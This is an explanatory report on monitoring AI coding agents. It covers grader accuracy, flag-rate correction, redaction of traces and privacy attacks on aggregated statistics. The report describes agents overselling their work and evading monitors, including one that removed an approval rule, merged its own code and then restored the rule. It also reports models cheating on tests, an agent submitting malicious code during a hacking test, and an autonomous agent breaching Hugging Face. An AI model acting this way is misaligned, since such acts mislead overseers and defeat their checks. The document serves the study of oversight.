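Defaults also change between versions. An older page from Braintrust described a server that sent no telemetry by default, and LangChain once collected only billing data from self-hosted clients. A security review that was correct at installation may therefore be wrong later. The most reliable check is a firewall that allows only the connections the client has approved and logs every other attempt. Langfuse publishes a list of hosts for this purpose and states that its software keeps running if they are unreachable. An Enterprise customer should still check its contract before blocking the licence reports.

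### Local graders and air-gapped networks

The only way to keep grading content inside the client's network is to run the grading model there. Watcher's settings should allow this, but Apollo Research doesn't recommend that configuration and hasn't tested it. The grading service uses Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation software, which can connect to many model providers, and clients can change both the model and the address that requests go to. The section on custom graders in Apollo's *Watcher Self-Host* uses OpenRouter, a hosted service that offers many companies' models, as its example of another provider. Apollo gives no example of a model on the client's own hardware.

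The gateway and Deep Review need answers in a fixed format and rely on the model's server to enforce it. If a local server doesn't enforce the format and the model doesn't follow it on its own, every grade fails. Triage is easier to move in-house because it needs only a single number. It also handles far more commands than the gateway, so moving it would greatly reduce the data leaving the deployment, although summaries and Deep Reviews would still send data out unless they also used a local model.

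An air-gapped deployment has no connection to outside networks. LangChain and Langfuse allow this. Braintrust's hybrid version can't be air-gapped because its interface and sign-in run on Braintrust's servers. An air-gapped Watcher would need the client's own sign-in proxy, internal copies of all the software, and local models for every grader. The agents would also need a local model, because isolating the graders protects very little if the agents still send each session to Anthropic.

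The first cost is hardware. Apollo suggests a server with four processor cores and 8 GB of memory, which is enough because other companies run the models. Running a capable language model takes specialised graphics processors and staff to maintain them. For example, GitLab, which sells a software development platform, instructs staff setting up offline AI agents to download the software and the model's weights on a connected machine, carry them across on physical media or through a controlled transfer system, and then start and configure each part. The machine running the model needs Nvidia graphics processors and drivers, and GitLab requires a special offline licence.

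The second drawback is that the grader may be less accurate. The client can use only models whose weights it can obtain, which rules out the Anthropic and OpenAI models that Watcher uses by default. Apollo's accuracy figures therefore don't apply, and the client would have to run a similar test itself. If the local grader detects 70 of 100 inserted failures, a reported failure rate of 2% probably understates the real one, unless false alarms offset the missed failures.

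Updates are the third drawback, because staff have to import and distribute every release. The local model also stays the same until someone brings in a new one. This helps an auditor because, if the prompts stay the same too, a change in the failure rate can't come from a new grader.

### Hugging Face's log analysis

A security incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, tested a local model on a real and urgent task. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure in July 2026. The system used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processes uploads, then collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

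Hugging Face staff wanted language models to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. They used it to help build a timeline, identify the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face reports that this took hours instead of the usual days, and that no attacker data or credentials left its environment.

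That last claim can only apply to the GLM-5.2 analysis, because the attacker had already taken credentials during the break-in. The earlier requests had also reached the commercial providers, whose filters had to receive them in order to block them. Hugging Face doesn't say whether those requests contained credentials. For a client deciding where to grade its traces, a refusal is the worst result, because the client has sent its data to the provider without getting a grade.

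The case shows that an open-weight model can do useful work on a large and difficult log, and that hosted models may refuse to process the material a security team most needs to understand. Watcher has fallback models, which suggests that Apollo expects refusals too. If the fallback also refuses, grading fails, so a client whose agents do security work should test its graders on such sessions beforehand. Hugging Face recommends having a capable local model vetted and ready before an incident.

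The Hugging Face case is much weaker evidence that local graders are as accurate as hosted ones. The hosted models never completed the task, so there were no hosted results to compare with GLM-5.2's, and Hugging Face published no error rate for GLM-5.2. The staff also knew that an attack had happened, whereas a routine grader has to find a few bad sessions among thousands of ordinary ones without raising too many false alarms. A live grader also has to answer within seconds. Few clients have Hugging Face's hardware or its experience in running models.

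### Questions about a particular deployment

- Which models grade the sessions, who runs them, and do the agents already send those companies the same material?
- What retention terms cover the grading account, and where does a session go if the first model refuses it?
- Who runs the sign-in service, and who can assign roles that give access to transcripts?
- Which telemetry and licence checks are on in the installed version, and which can the client switch off?
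- What session text appears in alerts, and who can read the channel they go to?
- Who operates and updates the servers, and does that party have access to the traces?
- Who reviews diagnostic files before they go to the vendor, and do any AI assistants have access to the server?
- Does the firewall's log of outgoing connections match the answers?

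## How central logging works and what full records add to totals

Central logging sends full traces outside the client's network by design. A vendor or auditor stores, grades and reads them on its own machines, as Apollo does in the hosted version of Watcher. The client loses control of the copies, and the vendor or auditor gains evidence it can examine repeatedly.

### From capture to deletion

Software on the client's side determines how much of a session gets into the trace. Many tools follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the records that programs keep of their own operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes a model's system instructions an opt-in field. An earlier version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required tools that capture prompts and replies to let users turn that capture off, partly because people may type in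 personal data. Nobody can recover text that the software never recorded, so an auditor who expects full traces should first check what the software is set to capture.

Redaction, the removal of names, credentials and other sensitive text, can happen before or after the upload. If the recipient does it, the password from the refund session has already left the company. If the client does it, the recipient can't see what is missing and has to trust the client's rules.

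The client's software then sends the trace over an encrypted connection. Uploads fail when a laptop is offline or its software is out of date, so the recipient needs a separate count of sessions to know whether any traces are missing.

The recipient has to keep its clients' data apart. It can give each client a separate database with its own encryption key, or put all clients in one database and label every row with its owner. The shared database is cheaper to run, but a single query without the right filter can show one client's traces to another. Strict separation makes it harder to compare traces from different clients, and such comparisons are one of the main reasons to collect traces centrally.

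Grading works much as it does in a self-hosted deployment, except that the recipient holds the traces behind every score and can check them. People then review the flagged sessions, and each flag they confirm or dismiss becomes a labelled example that the recipient can use to estimate how often its grader is wrong.

Deleting a trace completely is difficult because parts of it get copied elsewhere. An explanation may quote a password from the trace, a backup may hold the whole session, and a labelled example may have become part of a test set. A deletion promise that covers only the main database leaves these copies in place. Deleting a trace also prevents the recipient from rereading it later with a better grader. A later section covers legal duties to keep or delete records.

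### What redaction misses and what it destroys

Most redaction programs look for known patterns, so they miss some sensitive data. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, lists what its scanner misses, including passwords, database connection strings, several kinds of access token and personal data in general. The scanner would therefore miss both secrets in the refund session, the database password and the customer's details. NovaFabric offers a separate masking step for such data, but the client has to set it up.

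Baumann and colleagues cleaned their public dataset with the programs Presidio and TruffleHog and left out all images. They describe removing personal data from users' prompts and the agent's responses but do not mention tool output, where the refund customer's name and email address appeared.

Redaction can also remove the evidence an auditor needs while leaving people identifiable. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on the same traces. The researchers ran scripted data workflows with invented customers 240 times and planted a fault in 210 of the runs. In some of those, the workflow returned the wrong customer's records. One program read each exported trace and proposed a repair, while another tried to identify which of 32 customers the request concerned.

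When the repair program had the raw traces, all 210 faulty runs ended with correct output. After the researchers removed email addresses, keys and phone numbers by pattern matching, only 140 did. The program missed all 60 faults that involved the wrong customer's data, because it could no longer compare the customer in the request with the customer in the records. The attacker still identified the right customer in 225 of the 240 runs. When the researchers instead deleted whole fields, such as the record owner's email address, 140 runs again ended with correct output, and the attacker identified the right customer in 221.

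With the raw traces, the attacker singled out the right customer in only 65 runs. The traces exposed that customer in every run, but they often exposed other customers equally well, and the attacker couldn't tell which was the right one. Redaction removed many of the other customers' names but left details such as an encoded email address in a notification.

Two other exports did much better, preserving all the repairs without letting the attacker identify anybody. In one, the client's software makes the comparison itself and reports only the answer, for example that none of the records belong to the requested customer. In the other, the software replaces each identity with a pseudonym that stays the same throughout one run. However, Xu and colleagues wrote the pseudonym software to cover the same identity formats their attack searched for, so it might miss identities in a format they hadn't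 thought of.

They also tried a second, independently written repair program on 42 faulty runs. It succeeded in all 42 with pseudonyms and in 39 with the precomputed comparisons. In two of the three failures, the export lacked a file setting that the program needed. The loss is small, but it shows the basic limit of precomputed answers, which cover only the questions someone anticipated. Both exports also retained row counts, and an attacker who knew how many rows each customer had could identify the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs. The next section covers leaks through counts.

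Auditors can still answer some questions from redacted records. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tested a method for identifying which of several cooperating agents produced each part of a transcript. Replacing names, emails and phone numbers with placeholders barely changed the method's accuracy, presumably because the answer didn't depend on who the customer was. Other questions may depend on the redacted details, so an auditor should test redaction with the grader it plans to use, on traces with known failures.

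### What a flag rate can show

Suppose the client keeps its traces and reports only how often its grader raised a flag. Let f be the flag rate, p the true share of sessions with a failure, s the share of real failures that the grader flags, and b the share of benign sessions that it flags by mistake. The flags are a mixture of caught failures and false alarms:

f = s × p + b × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

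p = (f − b) / (s − b)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply the formula to language models that grade other models' work.

Suppose the payments company reports that its grader flagged 1.5% of sessions and that the grader catches 93% of real failures. If the grader also flags 1% of benign sessions, the true failure rate is 0.54%. If it flags only 0.5% of them, the true rate is 1.08%, twice as high. In 20,000 sessions, both cases produce 300 flags. About 101 of the flags are real and 199 are false alarms in the first case, compared with 201 and 99 in the second. Because the totals are identical, counting flags in more sessions can't distinguish the two cases.

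The table shows the true failure rate behind a 1.5% flag rate for other error rates.

| Benign sessions flagged (b) | Grader catches 93% | Grader catches 70% | Grader catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.61% | 2.14% | 3.00% |
| 0.5% | 1.08% | 1.44% | 2.02% |
| 1% | 0.54% | 0.72% | 1.02% |
| 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When failures are rare, false alarms matter more than missed failures, because nearly all sessions are benign and even a tiny error rate among them produces many flags. Apollo advertises a 93% catch rate for Watcher and a false-alarm rate under 1%. Even if those rates held for whole sessions, and Watcher flagged 1.5% of sessions, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.6%.

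But they don't describe whole sessions, and the correction only works if all the rates refer to the same unit. If a grader wrongly flagged one benign tool call in 1,000 and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 4.5% of benign sessions of 46 calls.

A grader's flag rate alone doesn't show how common defects are, even when that rate is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language-model grader that caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect in agents that handle customers' transactions. In one comparison the grader reported no defects, but according to the paper, this puts no upper limit on the true rate unless people have labelled some of the sessions. In the paper's hypothetical example, a grader this weak flags 10% of conversations, and the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on how often the grader raises false alarms.

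The formula also becomes unreliable when s and b are close together, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built graders to find faulty tests. Their grader for broken tools caught 17% of real cases and flagged 8% of benign ones. With a gap of only nine points, a one-point change in the flag rate moves the corrected estimate by 11 points.

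Error rates often don't carry over between clients, so a vendor can't always publish s and b once for every client to use. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes the correction conditional on labelled data that resemble the sessions in question. Mohl and colleagues used a grader to look for agents with improper access to answers. It flagged almost every session from a hacking benchmark, where looking for hidden information is part of the task. A company whose agents do security testing would probably see the same thing. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes that errors may cluster in the riskiest content, so it recommends drawing the labelled sample by the same random method as the main measurement.

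Totals show changes in the failure rate better than they show its level. If the grader, its prompt and the kind of work stay the same, a rise in the flag rate from 1.5% to 2.5% means that the true failure rate rose by about 1.1 percentage points, whether b is 0.5% or 1%. The client learns that failures became more common without knowing how common they were to begin with. This may be enough for self-monitoring, but an insurer setting a premium needs the level.

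Better totals would help outsiders too. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines what Anthropic and OpenAI publish about monitoring their own agents. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag transcripts with planted attacks, but later filters can discard flagged transcripts, and the company doesn't report what share reaches a person. GovAI wants companies to publish that share, along with the share that reviewers escalate, the share of agent activity they monitor and the delay before detection. These figures are still totals, but they describe the monitoring as well as the agents. Someone has to label transcripts to produce them, and outsiders who can't see the transcripts have to trust the labels.

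The labelling takes a lot of work. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate of s requires about 100 confirmed failures. If one session in ten contains a failure, a person has to read about 1,000 sessions to find that many. At the payments company's rate of 0.5% to 1%, they would have to read 10,000 to 20,000.

### How much graders disagree

Different models give the same session very different scores, so a flag rate depends heavily on the grader. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 models as graders on 2,904 coding sessions. An AI agent had inserted a failure into each session, such as an exposed credential or an unauthorised deletion, and each grader scored the session from 1 to 10 for that type of failure. The reference scores came from a more elaborate pipeline of several models, whose input identified the failure.

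In one session, which had a reference score of 8, the agent was asked to fix a bug and write tests, but it also ran a full production process and changed live data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the session a 2 because the process had finished without errors, while GPT-5.5 gave it a 7. In another session, which had a reference score of 2, the agent saved a website token that is public by design. Sonnet 4.6 also gave it a 2, but GPT-5.5 gave it a 7 and the small GPT-5.4 Nano gave it an 8. If clients flag sessions that score 7 or higher, a client using Sonnet 4.6 would report neither session and a client using GPT-5.5 would report both.

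The models ranked sessions more accurately than they scored them. The best single grader's ranking correlated at 0.90 with the reference ranking, but even strong models' scores were off by about a point on average, enough to move many sessions across a threshold. In a later experiment by Apollo Research, removing the scoring guide from a grader's prompt increased the average error in its scores but hardly changed its ranking. Two clients with different graders or prompts therefore can't compare flag rates, although each can probably trust its own list of the worst sessions.

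Running the same model several times helps little because it averages out random variation but not the model's bias. Combining models from different companies worked better. Models from one company tend to make the same mistakes. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with the reference. If a client reports that two graders confirmed a result, an auditor should ask whether both graders came from the same company.

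Language models produced the labels, as in Apollo's test of Watcher, so a grader scores well by agreeing with other models, which Apollo Research acknowledges. However, staff adjusted the pipeline until it matched their own judgement in 99 of 100 sessions they checked. Every session contained an inserted failure, so the study doesn't measure the rate of false alarms in ordinary work, which is the value of b needed for the correction. The finding of large disagreements between models is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on which model was right.

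Other tests support this. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) evaluated 22 language models as monitors and found large differences between them and a consistent trade-off between missed cases and false alarms.

### Adding up rare failures

A single client may never see a rare failure. If the failure occurs in one session out of 20,000, a client with 5,000 sessions has a 22% chance of having at least one case. Forty such clients have 200,000 sessions in total and should expect ten cases. Advocates of central logging can fairly point out that it lets the group learn about a danger most members would miss.

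But clients don't have to share traces for this. Each can count its own cases and send the number, and the sum is the same as if one organisation had held all the sessions. Pooling the counts also makes it more informative to find no cases. A client that finds none in 5,000 sessions can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 1,700. If all forty clients find none in 5,000 sessions each, the limit falls to about one in 67,000, provided that their graders would have caught every case.

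The clients have to report counts of confirmed failures, however. If the graders wrongly flag 0.5% of benign sessions, the forty clients will produce about 1,000 false flags, too many for the ten real failures to be noticeable in the total. Each client therefore has to review its flags before it reports, which comes to about 25 sessions per client, and all forty need the same definition of a failure. The sum also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Ten failures at one badly configured client and one failure at each of ten clients give the same total but call for different responses.

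### Questions that need the traces

A count covers only what someone has already decided to count. To find new kinds of failure, people or models have to read sessions without knowing exactly what they are looking for. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, did this with 8,600 coding sessions, most of them from the dataset of Baumann and colleagues. Its staff read individual sessions, noticed two recurring problems and then wrote graders for them. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* calls the first problem overselling, in which an agent presents its work as more complete or better tested than it is. The second is monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its work without permission.

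The graders found some overselling in 34.7% of the public sessions and some monitor evasion in 14.7%. About 2% of sessions had a severe case of each. One agent removed the rule that required a colleague's approval, merged its own code and then put the rule back. Baumann and colleagues had collected these sessions for general research on how developers use coding agents. If they had published only totals, nobody could have checked the sessions later for either problem.

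The same data show how traces can reveal a common cause. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for an agent to break. A count per user would have shown this concentration, but it would not have shown that many severe cases came from the same instructions, which told the agent to coordinate other agents and leave the coding to them. When those agents failed or the work seemed too small to delegate, the agent did the coding anyway and got around the safeguards. A client with two such cases might blame the model, while someone who can read cases from several clients could see that the instructions match and suggest changing them.

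Old traces are also useful when graders improve or an incident raises a new question. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a tool that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, built to search transcripts for cheating. The tool gives a language model a list of known ways to cheat on each test, plus a category for anything else. CAISI ran it on logs collected earlier for other purposes. It found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five of 498 programming tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug, and that GPT-5 had solved a hacking challenge three times by finding the answer online. Staff confirmed each successful case by hand but warn that the tool may have missed others. These cases would hardly change the overall scores. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common, but scores don't reveal them because a failed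 cheat and an honest failure both count as zero.

During a UK AISI test of hacking skills in 2026, an agent submitted malicious code to a real public software project, which raised an alert. Staff stopped the tests and reviewed the traces from all the runs for similar incidents, partly with automated scanning and partly by hand. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that they found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of the 122 runs. If UK AISI had kept only pass rates and alerts, it could have investigated the run that raised the alert but not the others.

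### When reading changed the result

A low score can mean that the model failed or that the test was broken. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked which was the case on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. Using results for 13 models on 50 tasks, they first looked for tasks that almost every model failed and tasks where the more capable models did relatively worse. Language models then read the logs, without being told the recorded result, and judged whether the agent deserved to pass. The researchers checked each task by hand.

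Half of the tasks were faulty. Nine had an official answer that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The headline measure was the share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts. Without the faulty tasks, its average across models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that the models scored under 2% on the faulty tasks, so those tasks roughly halved the original average. The search for faults started from tasks with low scores, so it would have been less likely to find faulty tasks that agents passed too easily.

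The totals for each task showed which tasks every model failed, but only the logs could show whether those tasks were broken or just hard. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but the logs also showed that simulated customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

In another case, the model had not tried to do the task. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study in which nine models each attempted 71 hacking challenges ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. About 30% of one model's transcripts were nearly the same unusual length, around 800 messages. In those, 95% of the model's messages were variations on a refusal, which it kept submitting as answers. The pass rate counted all of these attempts as failures, so it couldn't show whether the model could solve the tasks.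 Transcript length, again a simple statistic, pointed to the problem, but staff had to read the text to understand it.

Cheating can distort a result in the other direction. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than it had for any other public model in the same test setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, over 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours if it excluded them, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours for the last estimate. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. A client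 that reported only a success rate could have produced any of these results, and the reader would not have known that the result depended on how cheating was counted.

One objection is that language models now do most of the reading, which brings back the grader errors described above. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a particular behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than carrying out a long task. That seems right for clear cases. The graders that Mohl and colleagues built found benchmark tasks in which the code that the agent had to run contained the answer, a flaw that people reading at random might well have missed. But the graders also flagged many sessions in which human reviewers saw nothing wrong, sometimes because the graders lacked background. For example, one benchmark deliberately leaves out software packages so that the agent has to install them, and the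 graders took this for a fault.

Even with full traces, Transluce's staff often couldn't judge how much a skipped test mattered without seeing the rest of the code. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) treats knowledge of the test setup, including what the agent was told, as necessary for interpreting its logs. An external auditor who receives traces should also ask for the agent's instructions and a description of its environment.

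### Sending only some of the traces

A client can send some traces along with its totals. If it sends only flagged sessions, the auditor can see which flags are justified. In the earlier example, the true failure rate was either 0.54% or 1.08%, depending on the grader's false alarm rate. An auditor who read 100 of the 300 flagged sessions would find about 34 real failures in the first case and 67 in the second, a large enough difference to tell the two cases apart easily.

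Flagged sessions contain no failures that the grader missed, so the auditor can't estimate s from them and will tend to underestimate the failure rate. The client can also reduce the number of flagged sessions by raising the threshold. Flagged sessions are often the most sensitive ones. For example, a grader for exposed credentials selects the sessions that contain passwords, so the client should replace each password with a label before sending those sessions.

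A random sample is representative, so it is the right basis for estimating rates, but most sessions in it are uneventful. If 0.5% of sessions contain a failure, a random sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none. For a failure that occurs once in 20,000 sessions, even a sample of 1,000 has only a 5% chance of including a case if the failures are spread evenly. Random sampling also means sharing the work of many developers who did nothing unusual, which some clients may find harder to justify to their staff than sharing flagged sessions.

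The two selections work better together. Mohl and colleagues aimed to take 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, then weighted each by the number of transcripts it represented. At the payments company, an auditor might read 100 of the 300 flagged sessions and find 67 real failures, for an estimate of about 201 among all flagged sessions. The auditor might then read 1,000 of the 19,700 unflagged sessions and find one more failure, which would mean the grader missed about 20. The combined estimate is 221 failures, or 1.1% of all sessions. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged sessions, because finding one failure in 1,000 is compatible with anything from almost none to about 110 among all 19,700.

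*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* describes a more flexible version. A model scores every item for risk, and riskier items get a higher chance of selection. The analyst weights each selected item by the inverse of that chance, so an item with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten. This method finds more failures for the same amount of reading and still gives an unbiased estimate, as long as every item has some chance of selection and the labels are right. The client must not be able to influence the selection, which is hard to guarantee when the sessions and the random number generator are both on its machines.

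## What aggregated outputs reveal about people and clients

A client that doesn't want to share even a sample of its traces can send totals instead. A total contains no passwords or file paths, but comparing two totals can sometimes reveal what one person did. Suppose the payments company reports that its refunds team ran 120 agent sessions last month and that the grader flagged 9 of them. A second table covers only the team's permanent staff and lists 119 sessions and 8 flags. The team has one contractor, so subtracting one table from the other shows that the grader flagged the contractor's only session.

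This is called differencing. Both groups are large, so a rule against publishing figures for small groups would have allowed both tables. Reporting percentages wouldn't have helped either, because 7.5% of 120 is 9 and 6.7% of 119 rounds to 8.

### From counts back to people

Small groups make the calculation even easier. In a team of two, each engineer can subtract their own figures from the total to get the other's. In a team of five, four engineers who share their figures can work out the fifth's. If all five had a flagged session, or none did, the total reveals everyone's result without any subtraction.

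GitHub's reports on its Copilot coding assistant could allow such comparisons. GitHub's *Team-level Copilot usage metrics now available via API* (2026) describes team figures that administrators can break down by programming language, editor, feature and model. GitHub leaves out teams with fewer than five licensed users. Administrators can see each user's activity anyway, but the minimum could protect users if administrators passed the team figures to an outsider. The minimum applies to the whole team, so if only one person in a team of eight writes Rust, the team's Rust figures are that person's. GitHub also counts people in every team they belong to. If one team consists of another team plus one more engineer, both can meet the minimum, and the difference between their figures is that engineer's activity.

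Repeated reports create more opportunities to learn about individuals. GitHub's documentation describes daily team figures that go back up to 100 days. When someone joins a team, one day's change in the totals reveals little about them because everyone else's work also varies, but an average over several weeks reveals more. Reissued reports can reveal even more. If an engineer has their sessions deleted and the company then corrects last month's report, the two versions differ by exactly those sessions. Ted's *Research highlights*, a blog post about attacks on published statistics, describes research on a more harmful comparison. An attacker could reconstruct records from successive population surveys and look for people whose recorded gender had changed, which might expose transgender people.

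Leaving a small figure out of a table often fails to hide it, because readers can work it out from the others. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a table covering 100 conversations, which lists 70% as showing low frustration and 29% as showing medium frustration. Readers can infer that the remaining conversation showed high frustration, even if the table omits that row.

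An attacker with enough totals can go beyond single subtractions and reconstruct most of the data. For example, each session might have a hidden mark showing whether it was flagged, and the attacker might know which sessions exist and be able to learn roughly how many were flagged in any group of them. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, proved that such an attacker can recover nearly all the marks unless the counts contain substantial errors.

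*Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, gives the simplest version of the proof. Suppose there are 1,000 sessions and an attacker has a count of the flags in every possible group of them, each within 10 of the truth. The attacker tries possible patterns of flags until one fits every count to within 10. The group of sessions that really have no flags has a true count of 0, so its published count is at most 10, and the attacker's pattern can contain at most 20 flags there. By the same reasoning, the pattern misses at most 20 of the real flags, so the attacker is right about at least 960 of the 1,000 sessions.

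The attack doesn't need all of these combinations, which are too many for anyone to publish or search. According to Dwork and colleagues, it can work with about as many counts as there are sessions, provided that the errors are well below the square root of the number of sessions. For 10,000 sessions, that means roughly 10,000 counts, each off by much less than 100.

A weekly report with 20 totals for 3,000 sessions is far from this limit, but a dashboard that lets an auditor filter the same sessions might be close to it. Filtering by ten teams, seven days, five models and ten programming languages gives 3,500 combinations, more than the number of sessions, so many combinations would contain only one session.

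The US Census Bureau showed that reconstruction works on real tables. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) searched for individual records that would produce 34 sets of published counts. In 70% of census blocks, the smallest areas in the tables, only one set of records fit. Those blocks had 97 million residents. The rebuilt records gave each person's sex, age band, race and ethnicity but no name. Someone who already knew a person's sex, age and where they lived could often infer their race and ethnicity. Among 3.4 million people in these blocks whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common around them, such inferences were right 95% of the time.

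The census published far more tables than any monitoring report would. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Generate-then-Verify*, studied a harder case, household records with so many characteristics that the tables never pointed to a single solution. They proposed statements such as "exactly one household here has these characteristics" and then searched for records that fit all the tables but made the statement false. If none existed, the statement had to be true. In about 40% of the blocks tested, they could single out at least one household by eight of its ten characteristics. They treated the bureau's synthetic records as the truth because the real ones are confidential. A table of sessions by team, day, language and flag has much the same structure, so a client can't assume the table is safe just because most of its rows remain uncertain.

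An attacker may only want to know whether a certain person is in the data, which is sensitive if, for example, everyone in it has the same disease. For *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (2008), Homer, Szelinger and colleagues mixed DNA from as many as 231 people and tested whether they could tell if a person was in the mixture, given that person's genetic profile. At each of about 500,000 positions, they checked whether the person's DNA was closer to the mixture's average or to the average of a similar population. One position shows almost nothing, but if the person is in the mixture, their DNA tends to be slightly closer to the mixture's average, and these small differences add up. The test could detect people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA. Dwork and colleagues report that the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome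 Trust, a British research funder, responded by changing who could access such averages from the studies they fund.

A similar test could in principle work on flagged sessions. Someone who knew an engineer's usual tools, hours and programming languages could check whether the averages for flagged sessions were closer to that engineer's habits than the averages for all sessions were. But a monitoring report contains perhaps a few dozen averages, compared with Homer and colleagues' half a million, so the test would usually be inconclusive unless very few sessions were flagged.

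Aggregated results can support an unwelcome inference about a person without leaking that person's data. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a study linking smoking to cancer, which suggests something about every smoker's health, including smokers who didn't take part. Likewise, if aggregated results show that agents working on old payment code often expose passwords, readers may think worse of any engineer who maintains that code, even if the company left that engineer's sessions out of the results.

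### What totals reveal about the client

Totals can be sensitive for the company even when nobody can connect them to a person. Suppose a vendor receives the payments company's session counts by hour, team, language and model. The volume shows how much the company depends on agents, which is useful to a vendor about to negotiate a new contract. The hours suggest where the engineers live, and a burst of sessions at three on a Sunday morning probably means an outage. A rise in the use of a new programming language may be the first outside sign of a new product. If the report also counts tool calls by name, it may reveal internal projects, because companies often name their tools after what they do. The vendor may also receive some of this information as telemetry.

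Security figures are probably the most sensitive. If a report shows that one team's agents expose credentials in 12% of sessions, or that a fifth of the company's laptops have no monitoring, an attacker who obtains it knows which weaknesses to target. Minimum group sizes don't prevent this, because a total that covers 5,000 engineers protects each engineer quite well but still describes a single company.

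In its rules for sharing data about the use of Claude, Anthropic counts it as a harm if someone can link an identifiable organisation to a non-public activity, such as unannounced product plans. It regards this as an issue of commercial confidentiality rather than personal privacy.

Comparisons between clients create a further problem, because a vendor may offer to tell each client how it ranks against similar companies, including competitors. Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026) contains an antitrust complaint by the US government and six states against Agri Stats, which collects figures from competing meat processors and sells comparison reports back to them. The complaint calls the reports "loosely anonymized" and alleges that processors used them to forecast each other's plans and keep prices high. The alleged harm to shoppers didn't depend on identifying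 any individual. In 2009, the head of a large chicken producer told investors that raising production made no sense because information from Agri Stats showed that nobody else would.

The proposed settlement, filed in May 2026, would stop Agri Stats from sharing sales reports and most figures about single companies or facilities between competitors. Any data it still shared would have to be at least 45 days old on average. The settlement doesn't prove the allegations, and counts of AI sessions are much less useful for fixing prices than sales figures. But older figures and broader groups would also make an AI vendor's comparisons less revealing. Averages over only a few clients can also reveal a single client's figure. If a vendor publishes the average failure rate of three equally large banks, any two that share their rates with each other can work out the third's.

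### How Clio summarises conversations

Unlike counts, written summaries can describe patterns that nobody thought to look for, but they can also include private details. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to summarise how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

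1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information. Each kind of answer is a "facet". Ordinary software works out some facets, such as the number of messages.
2. Another model turns the answers to one question into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. A standard algorithm then sorts the conversations into groups, called clusters.
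3. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of answers from each remaining cluster, along with contrasting answers from other clusters, and writes a title and a short summary. It also has instructions to omit private information.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary contains private information.

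Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. The system has helped Anthropic find misuse that isn't visible in single conversations, including a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines.

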